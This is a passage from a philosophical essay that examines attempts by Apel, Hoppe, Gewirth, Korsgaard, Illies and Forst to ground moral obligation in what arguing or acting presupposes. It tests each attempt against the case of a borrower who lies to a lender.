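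Apel replies to this objection in the essay translated in Benhabib and Dallmayr. He grants that discourse separates the exchange of reasons from the pursuit of interests in a way that ordinary life does not. But he denies that it is merely one activity among others, with its own local rules. Whenever people dispute a claim, in any area of life, he argues, discourse is the only way to find out who is right. So if they settle a practical conflict by reasons, they must settle it by the norms of discourse. Anyone who asks whether ethics is binding has already acknowledged that reasons, rather than force or bargaining, should decide the matter.

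The last claim is too strong. By asking whether ethics is binding, the borrower acknowledges that reasons should decide that question, but it doesn't follow that he thinks reasons should decide who gets the money. Similarly, a general who asks a historian whether wars are ever just hasn't agreed to let the historian decide his next campaign. The rest of the reply so far gives only a hypothetical imperative, since it says that a person needs the norms of discourse if he wants to settle a conflict by reasons.

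Apel himself also gives up part of the connection between arguing and acting. In discourse people must mean what they say. Kant extended this duty even to answering a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, which Apel thinks would be irresponsible. A politician negotiating disarmament can't assume that the other side will argue honestly, because even if both sides are sincere, neither can be certain of the other. Apel therefore allows people who are responsible for others to act strategically, but requires them to work toward conditions in which they would no longer have to. This is sensible, but it means that a norm of arguing becomes a norm of acting only after someone decides how far it should apply, and the presuppositions of argument don't determine that.

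Habermas also tries to connect discourse with action, but according to Velasco he starts from action, whereas Apel starts from discourse. In everyday life people coordinate their actions by making claims to one another, such as that a statement is true or a request is proper, and they can already be asked to give reasons for these claims. Discourse continues the same activity more reflectively, so its norms are not foreign to ordinary life. On this account, using language to manipulate people is parasitic on using it to reach an understanding. The borrower's promise, for example, worked only because the lender thought it was sincere.

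But this shows only that not everyone could behave as the borrower does, which the borrower has already admitted. In his later work, Habermas does not claim to motivate the borrower. He says that agreement in discourse does not lead directly to action, and that a person may know there are no good reasons to act otherwise and still do so from other motives.

Kettner also thinks that acting and arguing are continuous. If I act for a reason and you tell me it wasn't good enough, we are already comparing reasons, which is what discourse consists in. This is true if I take up the challenge. But Kettner admits that the morality within discourse is "too thin" to compare with ordinary morality. It requires participants to treat one another as free and equal, and to consider how what they do in argument affects other people as reasoners. It would prohibit the borrower from misleading the lender during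 their discussion, but it doesn't cover theft.

People can also choose to live by this thin morality outside discussions, and Kettner hopes they will. He calls that choice an ethos of discourse, but says it is one moral outlook among several and that the rules of argument do not imply it.

He could perhaps have claimed slightly more. He lists, among the presuppositions of arguing, that discourse should remain open to new people and new objections, and he gives participants a shared responsibility for keeping it open. A government that has imprisoned its critics cannot then hold an open debate, so people who care about the debate have some reason to object to the imprisonment, even though it happened before the debate began. The norm therefore applies to some actions outside argument, including censorship, intimidation and possibly the neglect of schools, because they affect who can take part.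 But even this extended duty does not cover the wrong that the borrower did to the lender, who is poorer but can still take part.

### Hoppe's argument for self-ownership

The libertarian theorist Hans-Hermann Hoppe uses the same form of argument for a very different purpose. As Murphy and Callahan explain in *Hans-Hermann Hoppe's Argumentation Ethic* (2006), he takes from Habermas and Apel the idea that people who debate have implicitly agreed to certain norms, such as using only peaceful means of persuasion. He then argues that these norms include property rights. Eabrasu (2009), in *A Reply to the Current Critiques Formulated Against Hoppe's Argumentation Ethics*, quotes him at length, and the argument amounts to this:

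1. People can justify a norm only by arguing for it.
2. To argue, a person must have exclusive control over his own body, if only to say "I propose such and such."
3. So anyone who argues presupposes a right to that control.
4. So anyone who argues against the right contradicts himself.
5. A justifiable norm must hold for everyone without exception, so everyone owns his own body.

Hoppe attributes the fifth step to Kant's categorical imperative, which he treats as a version of the Golden Rule. He extends the argument from bodies to external things because, he argues, nobody could live to argue without using some of them, and he assigns each thing to whoever uses it first. Since taxation takes people's property without their consent, he concludes that only a society without a state can be justified, and that anyone who argues for a different one refutes himself by arguing.

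Murphy and Callahan reply with examples, which Eabrasu quotes. A person can argue with one kidney, so the argument does not rule out taking the other by force for someone who needs it. A person can support conscription in a national emergency without interfering with anybody's body during the discussion. Thomas Paine wrote part of *The Age of Reason* in prison, so people can argue even when others have taken away their right to do as they like with their bodies. Arguing requires the use of certain organs for a certain time, but not ownership of them.

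Their most awkward example for Hoppe involves followers of the economist Henry George, who hold that everyone is entitled to a share of land. One of them could use Hoppe's own method to argue that denying anyone a piece of land is self-contradictory, because nobody can argue without somewhere to stand.

Eabrasu defends Hoppe's argument, though he says he does not endorse it. He replies that the kidney example concerns the definition of self-ownership, not its justification. The ability to argue makes someone a self-owner, and a self-owner owns his whole body, including the parts he doesn't argue with. As for conscription, the contradiction is between what the speaker says and what he must presuppose to say it, so it doesn't matter whether any conscripts are present.

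Both replies assume what Hoppe had to prove. One can define a self-owner as someone who owns all of his body, but one must then show that arguing presupposes self-ownership in this sense and not merely the use of a brain and a mouth. And if the advocate of conscription presupposes only that people should be free from force while they discuss it, he can propose conscription without contradicting that presupposition.

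Eabrasu points out that land differs from bodies, since a person can borrow a place to stand but not a body. He can also give up control of a field by selling it, but he still controls his own limbs whatever he signs. Eabrasu concludes that using a body and owning it coincide. He argues that even a slave owns himself, because he still decides whether to obey or rebel, and that slavery wrongs him because of this self-ownership.

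"Ownership" has now changed its meaning. If it means the control that nobody can lose, slaveholders do not take it from slaves. Arguing may well presuppose ownership of this kind, but that control is a fact about people, not a right. If ownership means a right to be free from coercion, slavery does violate it, but a person can evidently argue even when nobody respects that right. Eabrasu answers that a slave whose master gives him two hours a day to speak freely is not a slave during those two hours. This is nearly what Murphy and Callahan had said, because if two hours of freedom are enough for arguing, arguing presupposes no more than that.

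### Whether Hoppe misapplies the argument

Hoppe's third step mistakenly infers that people have a right to something from the fact that they need it in order to argue. People also need oxygen and a working liver to argue, whether or not anybody accepts a norm about them. Apel does not make this mistake, because he begins from a norm, that participants should judge objections on their merits, and says that people must accept it to understand what they are doing as argument. So the failure of Hoppe's argument does not by itself discredit Apel's.

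One could repair Hoppe's argument by starting from a norm too, such as Habermas's fourth presupposition, that there should be no coercion. Norbert Slenzok recommends a similar repair, using Apel's approach to answer Hoppe's critics and interpreting Hoppe's ethics as a theory of how rational people can avoid conflict. *Limited Self-Ownership*, an article in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, holds that even the most generous reading fails, and that the familiar counterexamples all result from flaws of principle. The repaired version would at least escape the objection about livers. But a ban on coercion in debate doesn't cover conscription or taxes unless it also applies outside the debate, and to extend it that far Hoppe needs the same step as Apel.

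Apel and Hoppe both extend the norms of arguing beyond the debate and reach opposed conclusions, which suggests that the step is unsafe. Apel argues in the essay translated in Benhabib and Dallmayr that free discussion has always depended on a state to defend it and enforce the law, and he regards the wish to do without one as a dangerous fantasy. Hoppe concludes that the state is unjust. Each could accuse the other of contradicting himself merely by arguing. If the norms apply only within the debate, neither conclusion follows, and each man can demand only that the other not try to win by threats.

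## Arguments from what acting presupposes

The borrower can stop arguing whenever he likes, and the rules of argument then no longer apply to him. He can't stop acting so easily, because walking away from the lender is an action, and so is deciding to stay in bed all day. Some philosophers therefore look for moral commitments in what people must accept in order to act. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* describes two of Korsgaard's best-known arguments as starting from something all agents unavoidably do. Beyleveld holds that anyone who can reason and pursue purposes has to face the question of what they may do, even if they never discuss it with anyone.

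Starting from action would also prevent the borrower from treating assertion as a special case. If acting for any purpose involves a moral commitment, then so does lying for money, whether or not the borrower ever says that no one need justify their actions.

### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth gave the most detailed argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He does not try to deduce duties from facts about people. He asks what an agent, meaning someone who acts voluntarily for purposes they have chosen, must judge from their own standpoint. He calls a judgement dialectically necessary if an agent cannot reject it without implicitly denying that they are an agent. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

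1. I act for a purpose, which I count as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to act at all, or to have any general chance of success.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must hold that other people ought not to take them from me, which is to claim a right to them.
5. Being an agent is sufficient ground for this claim.
6. So I must accept that every agent has the same right.

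In the first step, "good" means only "worth pursuing". A burglar considers his burglary good in this sense, and a man who drinks too much may consider the next drink good even though he knows it will harm him. The argument is therefore meant to apply to the borrower, however selfish his purpose.

Freedom is control over one's behaviour through one's own informed and unforced choice. Well-being has three levels. The basic level includes life, health, food and shelter. The next, which Gewirth calls nonsubtractive, is whatever a person needs to keep their ability to act undiminished, such as not being the victim of theft or broken promises. The additive level is whatever expands that ability, such as education and income. The borrower damaged both of the lender's necessary goods. He damaged the lender's freedom by deceiving him, which left his choice uninformed, and his well-being by breaking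 the promise to repay.

Gewirth calls the right claimed in the fourth step prudential rather than moral, because it protects the agent's own interest in acting successfully. It becomes moral only in the last step, when the agent has to grant it to everyone. The conclusion is the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires all agents to respect their own freedom and well-being and that of the people their actions affect. It also requires them to help people who cannot secure these goods by themselves, if the helper would not suffer a comparable loss.

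Strictly speaking, Gewirth concludes only that every agent must *hold* that all agents have these rights. He thinks this is enough in practice, because what a rational agent ought to do is what he must accept that he ought to do. (David Enoch objects that a person may not care what being an agent requires.)

### How Gewirth's principle differs from Kant's

Even if every step of Gewirth's argument holds, he may not have proved the categorical imperative. Beyleveld, who has defended the argument for decades, compares Gewirth's principle with Kant's in *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant’s Maxim of Reason*. He reads Kant's formula of universal law as a requirement to act consistently with whatever every agent must accept. On this reading, Kant and Gewirth agree about the formula but give it different content.

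The main difference is over consent. Under Gewirth's principle, agents may waive their rights, so if the lender had known the truth and handed over the money anyway, the borrower would not have wronged him. Agents may also damage their own health or end their own lives, as long as they do not harm others disproportionately. Kant's formula of humanity forbids people to maim or kill themselves, with narrow exceptions, and he objected even to selling a tooth. Beyleveld concludes that Gewirth's principle leaves no room for perfect duties to protect oneself, which are central to Kant's ethics. But Gewirth gives people a right to be helped, whereas Kant treats helping as an imperfect duty.

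Beyleveld traces these differences to the principle behind hypothetical imperatives, that a person who pursues an end ought to take the necessary means or give up the end. He thinks an agent must accept this principle to understand what acting for a purpose is. Since Kantians also regard it as binding, he argues that they should adopt Gewirth's principle instead of the formula of humanity. But the principle behind hypothetical imperatives requires a person only to look after the means to their own ends, so it leads to Gewirth's principle only if the steps that extend the argument from oneself to other people hold.

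### From needing something to having a right to it

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the English philosopher Bernard Williams attacked an argument modelled on Gewirth's. He accepted its last step, that if being an agent is enough to give one person a right, it is enough to give everyone that right, but he objected to the earlier move from needing something to claiming a right to it. The borrower needs his freedom, so he has a reason to resist anyone who tries to lock him up. But Williams says that one person's reasons are "not in themselves reasons for another's doing anything". The lender has a similar reason to protect his own freedom, but the argument has not yet given either man a reason to protect the other's.

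Williams raises two more objections. First, if wanting freedom entitled the borrower to it, wanting the lender's money would entitle him to that too. Second, the borrower does not have to lay down any rule about interference, since he can want people to leave him alone without thinking that they are either permitted or forbidden to interfere.

Beyleveld (2013), in *Williams' False Dilemma*, agrees that these objections defeat the argument Williams presents, but denies that it is Gewirth's. On his account, Gewirth begins from what agents must accept to understand themselves as agents, not from what they want. This includes the principle that one ought to take the necessary means to one's ends. Freedom and well-being are means to every end, so the borrower must accept that he ought to defend them, unless he is willing to lose some of his ability to act. The borrower wants the lender's money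 only because of a purpose he happens to have, so there is no similar argument for a right to it.

This answers the objection about the money, but the borrower still has to get from "I ought to defend my freedom" to "other people ought not to take it". Beyleveld offers two arguments for this step. The first is that if a person ought to do something, then by the same standard he ought to have what he needs to do it. The borrower can't defend his freedom if the lender has already taken it, so he must hold that the lender ought not to take it. The second is that the borrower's duty to oppose interference fits only the view that interference is forbidden. If he thought it required or permitted, he would have to put up with it, and if he thought it neither permitted nor forbidden, he would be free not to oppose it.

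A boxer ought to guard his head if he wants to win. He must oppose all his opponent's punches, but he can still think his opponent is permitted to throw them. So someone who thinks interference is permitted is not committed to putting up with it. Even if there were no rules about punching, the boxer would not be free to drop his guard, because he would still have his own reason to keep it up. Boxers have agreed to fight, and punching someone in the face outside the ring is wrong, but the argument can't use that judgement as a premise because it is the kind of moral judgement the argument is supposed to establish.

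### From one agent to every agent

Suppose the borrower does claim a right to his freedom and well-being. Beyleveld distinguishes two ways of generalizing from what one agent must accept. If the borrower must accept that he ought to defend his own freedom, then the lender must accept that he ought to defend his own. Beyleveld calls this distributive universalization, and hardly anyone disputes it. Collective universalization also requires the borrower to treat the lender's necessary commitment as binding on himself. Gewirth's principle needs the collective kind, which Beyleveld admits is "highly contested".

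Gewirth defends it with what he calls the argument from the sufficiency of agency. Suppose the borrower says that he has a right to freedom because he is cleverer than the lender. This implies that he would lack the right if he were less clever. But a less clever borrower would still be an agent, and would still have to claim the right. So he can't make the right depend on cleverness, wealth, or anything else an agent might lack. The only condition left is being an agent, which the lender also meets.

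This is a good argument against many excuses for privilege. But it shows only that being an agent is enough to make a person *claim* the right, and Gewirth needs it to be enough for *having* the right. Simply being a candidate in an election commits a person to maintaining that she should win. If she says that she should win because of her experience, a less experienced candidate would still have to say the same of herself. It does not follow that being a candidate is enough to deserve to win, or that each candidate must accept that all the others should win as well. It is harder to stop being an agent than to withdraw from an election, but this only makes the claim harder to avoid.

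Williams thought that anyone taking this step faced a dilemma. If the borrower's reasons come from his own particular purposes, they do not bind him to respect the lender. His reasons may be the same as everyone else's if they come from what he would accept as "a rational agent and no more", but nobody is only that. Williams thought Gewirth had the first problem and Kant the second.

Beyleveld replies that this is a false choice. The borrower cannot understand himself as the particular agent he is without understanding that he is an agent, so whatever he must accept as an agent also binds him as the man who needs a loan. He and the lender then have the same reason to defend their own freedom, namely that each is an agent. According to Beyleveld, the borrower must therefore recognize that the lender's will has the highest authority over the lender's person, just as his own will has over his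 own person. If he interfered against the lender's will, he would be putting his own will in its place.

Beyleveld is right that a person is always both a particular agent and an agent. But two people can have the same reason without having a reason to do the same thing. Each of two boxers ought to guard his own head because he is boxing, and each agrees that the other ought to guard his. Yet each alone decides whether to keep up his guard, and his opponent still tries to get past it.

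Beyleveld considers a similar objection: the borrower could agree that the lender ought to defend his freedom whenever he can, and then make it impossible for the lender to do so. He answers that this would make the lender's duty subject to the borrower's will, which is incoherent if the lender alone has authority over that duty. But a man who steals a fire extinguisher claims no authority over whether its owner ought to put out a fire, even though he makes it harder for the owner to do so.

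In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld also makes a more modest argument. He argues that even if collective universalization fails, anyone who already believes in treating all agents with equal concern and respect must accept Gewirth's principle, because they have to give other people's need for freedom and well-being the same weight as their own. He applies this to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose first article declares all human beings equal in dignity and rights. The argument would be useful to people who accept that equality and want to know what it requires, but the borrower has not accepted it.

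### What the computer check established

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth’s Proof*, translated Gewirth's argument into a formal language and used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify that the conclusion follows from the premises. They first proved that each agent must, from their own standpoint, claim a right to freedom and well-being. In April 2019 they added a proof of the stronger conclusion that each agent must accept such a right for every agent. They also used the software to find a small model in which all the premises are true, so the premises do not contradict one another.

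The proof is therefore valid. To make it valid, though, they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated, or had stated differently:

- **Agency is essential to agents.** If someone is an agent, this holds from every agent's perspective.
- **What is necessarily good ought to be.** If something is good for an agent almost by definition, and it is possible, then it ought to come about.
- **"Ought" implies "ought to be able to".** If something ought to be the case, then it also ought to be possible.
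- **Interference removes the possibility.** Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is no longer possible in the actual circumstances.

The last premise is odd, because it implies that when a drought makes someone's well-being impossible, some person must have interfered with it. But the second premise matters most. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as the weakest implicit premise they could find that would make the proof work. It goes from what is good *for an agent* to what ought to be, without saying for whom. Their symbol for obligation applies to a state of affairs and doesn't specify whose obligation it is or from whose point of view it holds.

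The borrower would accept only that his well-being ought to come about as far as his own purposes are concerned. The added premise drops this qualification, so everyone's well-being simply ought to come about, and the rest of the proof turns this into a duty not to interfere. The program then generalizes from one agent to all agents by an ordinary rule of logic, because nothing in the proof depends on which agent it started with. Gewirth had insisted that this step was purely logical, and Williams had agreed. The check therefore supports Williams's view that the difficulty lies earlier in the argument.

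Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, call the issues they fixed minor and say they do not aim to defend Gewirth's theory. The fixes may be minor as repairs to a proof, but the second premise contains most of what a sceptic would dispute.

### Korsgaard's regress

Korsgaard also starts from action, but she argues for the value of humanity, so her conclusion is closer to Kant's. *The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard 1992), her Cambridge lectures, begins from the fact that people can reflect on their desires. Unlike a thirsty dog, a thirsty woman can ask whether her thirst is a good reason to drink, and she needs an answer before she can act on that desire.

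Korsgaard thinks our reasons come from our practical identities, the descriptions under which we value ourselves. A woman who values herself as a nurse has a reason to stay late with a patient. If she asks why being a nurse should matter, she might answer that she belongs to a community that needs nurses, but then she can ask why that matters too. Korsgaard ends the regress with the woman's identity as a human being, a creature that can't act without reasons and so needs some practical identity to supply them. If she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must value the humanity that makes her need such identities. Korsgaard concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all".

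The regress can also start from a person's ends. The borrower treats getting the money as worth pursuing. Korsgaard, following Kant, thinks that ends like money are not good in themselves and matter only because they matter to someone. The borrower therefore treats his own choice as able to make things worth pursuing, and so treats himself as valuable. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard says that people express the value they necessarily place on themselves when they take what is good for them to be good absolutely.

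The regress might stop at either of two points before it reaches humanity. First, the nurse may stay late because the patient is in pain, and think that his pain would matter even if she placed no value on herself. Second, something can be the source of a thing's value without being valuable itself. Illness makes medicine worth having, but nobody has to value illness. So even if the borrower's ends matter only because he has chosen them, Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that he must value himself as the one who chooses. He probably does value himself, as most people do, but she still has to show that he must value the lender.

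### Whether reasons are public

Korsgaard does not think consistency alone can show this. According to Beyleveld's *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, she holds that consistency can require me to admit that your desires are reasons for you, just as mine are for me, but cannot require me to share your reasons. She thinks Gewirth fails because he treats reasons as private and then tries to show that each person's private reasons commit them to respecting other people's. Even if he succeeded, she says, I would only have duties *about* you that I owed to myself, not duties that I owed to you.

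She responds that reasons are public "in their very essence". Like Apel, she appeals to Wittgenstein's argument against private languages, which she thinks applies to reasons as well as meanings. She argues that when I hear your words as words and not as noise, I acknowledge that you are someone.

She illustrates this with one stranger tormenting another. The victim asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realizes that he would resent it as well as dislike it, because he would think the other person was obliged to stop. The obligation would come from his own objection, and he would think himself entitled to object just because he is human. But the victim is human too, so her objection obliges him to stop.

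Beyleveld rejects the charge that Gewirth assumes reasons are private. Gewirth assumes only that people can act for one another's purposes. The duties he argues for are also owed to someone, because the other person can release us from them, as the lender could release the borrower from his debt. Beyleveld then argues that Korsgaard's use of Wittgenstein shows much less than she thinks. At most, it shows that the tormentor must recognize his victim as a person. It doesn't support the premise that matters, which is that the tormentor thinks others have duties to him simply because he is human.

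Calling a reason "public" can also mean either that other people can understand it or that it gives them a reason to act too. Wittgenstein's argument could show only that reasons are public in the first sense. The lender understands why the borrower wants the money, but that does not give the lender a reason to let him keep it.

The victim's question often works, because most people resent being harmed and don't merely dislike it. The borrower can say that if someone cheated him, he would be furious and try to get his money back, but would no more think he had been wronged than if the wind had taken his hat. He may well be lying. If he does think that cheating him would wrong him, simply because he is a person, then Korsgaard's argument applies to him and he has no good reply. But acting does not by itself require anyone to think this.

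### Illies's argument from normative consistency

Illies tries to avoid the flaws he finds in both Apel and Gewirth. His argument from normative consistency begins with judging, which nobody who acts for reasons can avoid. Pekka Väyrynen's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets it out in detail. A shortened version runs:

1. I cannot avoid making judgements that are true or false.
2. In judging, I am committed to regarding it as good that I judge truly.
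3. So I ought to aim at judging truly, and this applies to the judgement in step 2 as well.
4. That judgement cannot mean that my judging truly is good only for me.
5. So it must mean that everyone's judging truly is good for everyone.

Illies defends the first two steps by retorsion, since anyone who disputes them must make a judgement to do so. He then argues the same way for freedom to act, and concludes that everyone must value everyone's freedom, so long as it does not curtail the freedom of others. If he is right, he has a direct objection to the borrower's lie, because the lie was meant to make the lender judge falsely that he would be repaid.

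The argument depends on its fourth step. Illies says that if I call something "good only for me", I am talking about my own system of values from outside it. I must then say what makes this further judgement true. If its truth is also good only for me, I need another judgement about that, and so on without end. Väyrynen says he does not fully understand this objection, but points out that a person can judge *in accordance with* his values without making a judgement *about* them. He also thinks the objection would prove too much. Every rational agent is committed to wanting the necessary means to his ends, and by the same reasoning his wanting them would have to be a value for everyone. The lender would then have to value the borrower's desire to deceive him.

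Väyrynen's main criticism is that step 2 has another consistent reading, on which each person's judging truly is good for that person. This applies to everyone, so the borrower is not claiming any special status, but it does not require anyone to value other people's true judgements. A poker player wants to judge his opponents' cards correctly and wants them to misjudge his, yet he can readily agree that judging correctly would be good for them. Väyrynen suspects that Illies overlooks this reading because he assumes that a person who regards something as good must also favour it. That assumption is plausible when the thing is good for the person himself, but not when he is only admitting that it is good for someone else.

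Väyrynen also questions whether true judgement is valuable for its own sake even to the person judging. It may matter only because people with true beliefs usually get what they want. The requirement to judge truly would then be only a hypothetical imperative, but Illies needs a categorical one.

### How an egoist can universalize

The reading that Väyrynen proposes for Illies's argument also explains what goes wrong in Gewirth's. It depends on the difference between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons, which one can state as two principles:

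- **Agent-relative:** for every person *x*, if something is good for *x*, then *x* has a reason to bring it about.
- **Agent-neutral:** for every person *x* and every person *y*, if something is good for *x*, then *y* has a reason to bring it about.

Both principles apply to everyone without exception. The first doesn't imply the second, because it doesn't specify what reasons one person's good gives anyone else, and an egoist accepts the first but rejects the second.

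Suppose the borrower is an egoist who holds that each person should pursue their own good. He concludes that he should lie to the lender if he can get away with it, and that the lender should check his references and refuse the loan or, if he has already lent the money, take him to court. He can agree that the lender has excellent reasons to do all this and still give him a false address. He would contradict himself if he said that the same person both should and should not do the same thing, but his claims are about different people. It can be true both that the lender should try to find him and that he should try not to be found.

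The egoist who borrows money can say that the lender should sue him without wanting to be sued. People often use "should" to say what someone has reason to do, whatever they themselves would like. A bidder at an auction can see that her rival should make one more bid and still hope that he doesn't. The objection that the borrower is recommending a lawsuit he doesn't want assumes that "should" always expresses a wish. If it did, the egoist would indeed have wishes that could not all come true. He would be foolish to explain his principle to the lender before he had the money, but keeping a principle secret does not contradict it.

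This is also why the meaning of "right" matters in Gewirth's fourth step. If the borrower claims a right that everyone has a reason to respect, he must grant the same right to the lender. But he can act, and look after his freedom and well-being, without claiming such a right. If claiming a right means only that his own purposes require other people to leave him alone, he does have to claim it, but he can grant the lender the same kind of right and still take the lender's money.

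By taking this position, the borrower gives up a complaint. If the lender deceives him in return, he can resist and regret his carelessness, but he can't complain that the lender had a reason not to do it. Most people would find this hard to accept, because they think that others have a reason not to hurt them, not only that they have a reason to avoid being hurt. Anyone who thinks so already accepts some agent-neutral reasons. Gewirth and Korsgaard can fairly ask them why only their own pain should provide such reasons, but an egoist who never makes the complaint doesn't have to answer.

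## From owing reasons to a universal law

If one of these arguments had worked, the borrower would owe the lender a justification for his lie. He could give one by saying that he needed the money. The lender would find this outrageous, but a duty to give reasons doesn't explain what is wrong with that reason. To get to the categorical imperative, the lender needs a standard that "I needed the money" fails to meet, and he has to show that anyone who owes reasons must accept it.

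### What "universal" can mean

Philosophers often say that moral reasons must be universal. They may have any of these requirements in mind:

- **Consistency:** if something is a reason for one person, it is a reason for anyone else in a relevantly similar position.
- **Acceptability:** a justification must use reasons that the people affected could accept.
- **Universal law:** a person may act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will as a law for everyone.

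Consistency is the easiest to defend. A doctor who prescribes a drug for one patient and refuses it to another should be able to point to some difference between the two patients. But the borrower, like any egoist, can accept consistency without giving anything up. He agrees that needing money is an equally good reason for anyone else to lie, and hopes that few of them act on it.

The formula of universal law requires that the borrower be able to will that everyone *act* on the reason, which goes well beyond admitting that they have it. The lender can't derive this requirement from that admission by telling the borrower that he is no different from anyone else, because the borrower never claimed to be different.

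The formula also relies on a premise about how other people would respond. Kant assumes that if everyone short of money made false promises to repay loans, no one would believe them. Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, points out that people are often more trusting than that. Airlines publish timetables they know they can't keep, and passengers still believe them and plan around them. A Kantian can reply that the test concerns what rational people would believe, and that a rational lender would stop trusting such promises. Millgram thinks this reply is the most in Kant's spirit. But then the borrower's maxim fails because of what lenders ought to conclude, which has nothing to do with treating like cases alike.

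Acceptability and universal law are different tests, but they are easy to confuse because the borrower's lie fails both. The lender could not accept it, and it would not work if everyone did it. Millgram discusses a collector who resolves to buy clockwork trains and never sell any. This maxim is acceptable to everyone it affects, including the dealers, who are delighted. It still fails as a universal law, because if everyone bought trains without selling them, there would be none to buy. Millgram takes this result seriously and thinks the collector needs a more careful maxim, perhaps one that mentions that collecting is only one of the roles people can have. Killing for revenge fails the test of acceptability, since the victim could hardly accept it. But revenge would still be possible if everybody took it, so it is hard to find a contradiction in the universalized maxim.

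So even if the lender proved that people owe each other acceptable reasons, he would not yet have proved the formula of universal law. He would be closer to the formula of humanity, which forbids using people in ways they could not agree to. Kant thought both formulas express the same law, but the examples of the train collector and the avenger give some reason to doubt this.

### The gap in Kant's derivation

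Kant may have passed too quickly from one of these ideas to another. In the first part of the *Groundwork*, he considers someone who acts from duty. She is not trying to obtain anything she desires, so her principle can't come from a desired object. Kant concludes that only "the conformity of actions as such with universal law" is left to guide her (4:402). He then writes "that is" and states the formula of universal law, as though he were only rephrasing this conclusion.

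Bruce Aune argued in 1979 that he was not, because one can know that an action conforms to a universally valid law without knowing whether one could will its maxim as a universal law. McCarty (2015), in *About the Groundwork*, explains that Aune used the British philosopher W. D. Ross as a counterexample. Ross agreed that actions should conform to principles valid for everyone but rejected Kant's principle of duty, and he doesn't seem to have contradicted himself. A utilitarian could take the same position, since she believes that a law to produce as much happiness as possible binds everyone, whatever they want. Allen Wood makes the related complaint that it is no use telling people to conform to universally valid laws without telling them which laws those are.

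Marina writes in *Kant's Derivation of the Formula of the Categorical Imperative* that Henry Allison concedes the gap is significant. Gaut and Kerstein (2011) call this the received view and dispute it in *The Derivation without the Gap*.

The gap matters to the lender because the borrower could agree that a real justification must conform to a law valid for everyone, and then propose "Let each look after himself" as that law.

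McCarty replies that Aune and Wood have misunderstood the phrase "conformity to universal law". They take it to mean obeying particular laws, whereas he thinks Kant meant something more like respecting the rule of law. He finds the idea in Kant's *Prolegomena*, published two years before the *Groundwork*. Scientists discover particular laws of nature by experience, but they have to presuppose that nature is lawful in order to look for laws at all. In the same way, McCarty argues, an action conforms to universal law if its maxim could belong to a coherent system of laws for human conduct. The borrower's maxim could not, since as a law it would destroy the promises it depends on. On this reading, the formula of universal law does restate the sentence before it. A longer version of the defence, McCarty's *Kant's Derivation of the Formula of Universal Law* (2010), also relies on a principle about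 natural purposes that he thinks readers have neglected.

This makes good sense of Kant's "that is", and of his habit of comparing moral laws to laws of nature. But a scientist must presuppose that nature is lawful in order to do science, while the borrower can get his loan without presupposing anything similar about human conduct. He only needs enough people to keep their promises that lenders stay in business. McCarty may have closed the gap in Kant's text, where the task is to say what a categorical imperative would require if there were one. But the borrower can still ask why his maxim must fit into a system.

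### Forst's right to justification

The German philosopher Rainer Forst builds his theory on acceptability. His argument, parts of which Besch, in *On the Right to Justification and Discursive Respect*, sets out as numbered claims, runs roughly as follows:

1. People must justify a claim in the way that its own claim to validity requires.
2. Anyone who makes a moral claim holds that a norm is valid reciprocally and generally.
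3. So they must support it with reasons that no one can reject reciprocally and generally.
4. So everyone subject to the norm has a right to such reasons, and other people have a duty to give them.

Reciprocity means that no one may demand what they deny to others, or impose interests and values on people who need not share them. Generality means that everyone to whom a norm applies must have an equal part in justifying it. Forst uses Kant's example of the false promise. The lender "cannot possibly agree" to the way the borrower treats him, so the borrower has failed to respect him as an equal who may ask for reasons. Forst thinks the categorical imperative requires this kind of respect.

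Habermas had hoped to derive his principle (U) from rules of argument that were not themselves moral. Forst thinks this could never work, because a procedure can't produce more normative force than people put into it. He therefore assumes a duty to justify norms from the start. In his view, a person with practical reason knows both how to justify norms and that they have a duty to do so. Particular moral requirements rest on "one basic categorical imperative", which is to respect others as people to whom one owes reasons.

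Forst states this position openly, so he avoids the objection that he has hidden a moral assumption in a neutral premise. But he can't help the lender prove the duty to someone who denies it. His argument applies to the borrower only if the borrower makes a moral claim of his own. If the borrower says he was *entitled* to lie, he is proposing a norm that lenders would have to put up with. By Forst's argument, he then needs a reason for it that the lender can't reject, and "I needed the money" isn't one. If he says only that he has no duty to justify himself, he isn't asking the lender to put up with anything. He can defend this like any other claim that something doesn't exist, by showing that the arguments for the duty fail.

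Besch doubts that even moral claims commit people to Forst's standard. In one sense, a person justifies an action by saying what made it reasonable from his own point of view. The borrower has already done this, so a right to justification in this sense would be trivial. Forst needs the much stronger view that norms are valid only if everyone they affect could accept them. Many people make moral claims without believing this. A religious woman may hold that cruelty is wrong because God forbids it, and that it would be wrong even if cruel people could never see why. She claims that the norm applies to everyone without claiming that everyone could accept her reason for it.

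Besch finds it highly plausible that people should have a say in the norms that affect them. But he objects that reasonable people disagree about whether everyone should have an equal say, and about what having a say involves. Forst rejects other theories of human rights because they start from ideas about the good that people can reasonably reject. Besch concludes that Forst's theory does the same, since it depends on the good of equal standing in discussion. It therefore justifies human rights only to people who accept that good.

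Newey (2016), in *The Justification of Basic Rights*, asks how far the duty extends. A man who hums in the street affects the people he passes, but it would be absurd for them to demand a justification. Forst can agree, because he applies the right to justification only "in the relevant contexts of moral action". But then we have to determine which contexts are moral before we can tell who owes reasons to whom. The lender is sure that the loan is a moral matter because he already thinks it is wrong to cheat people.

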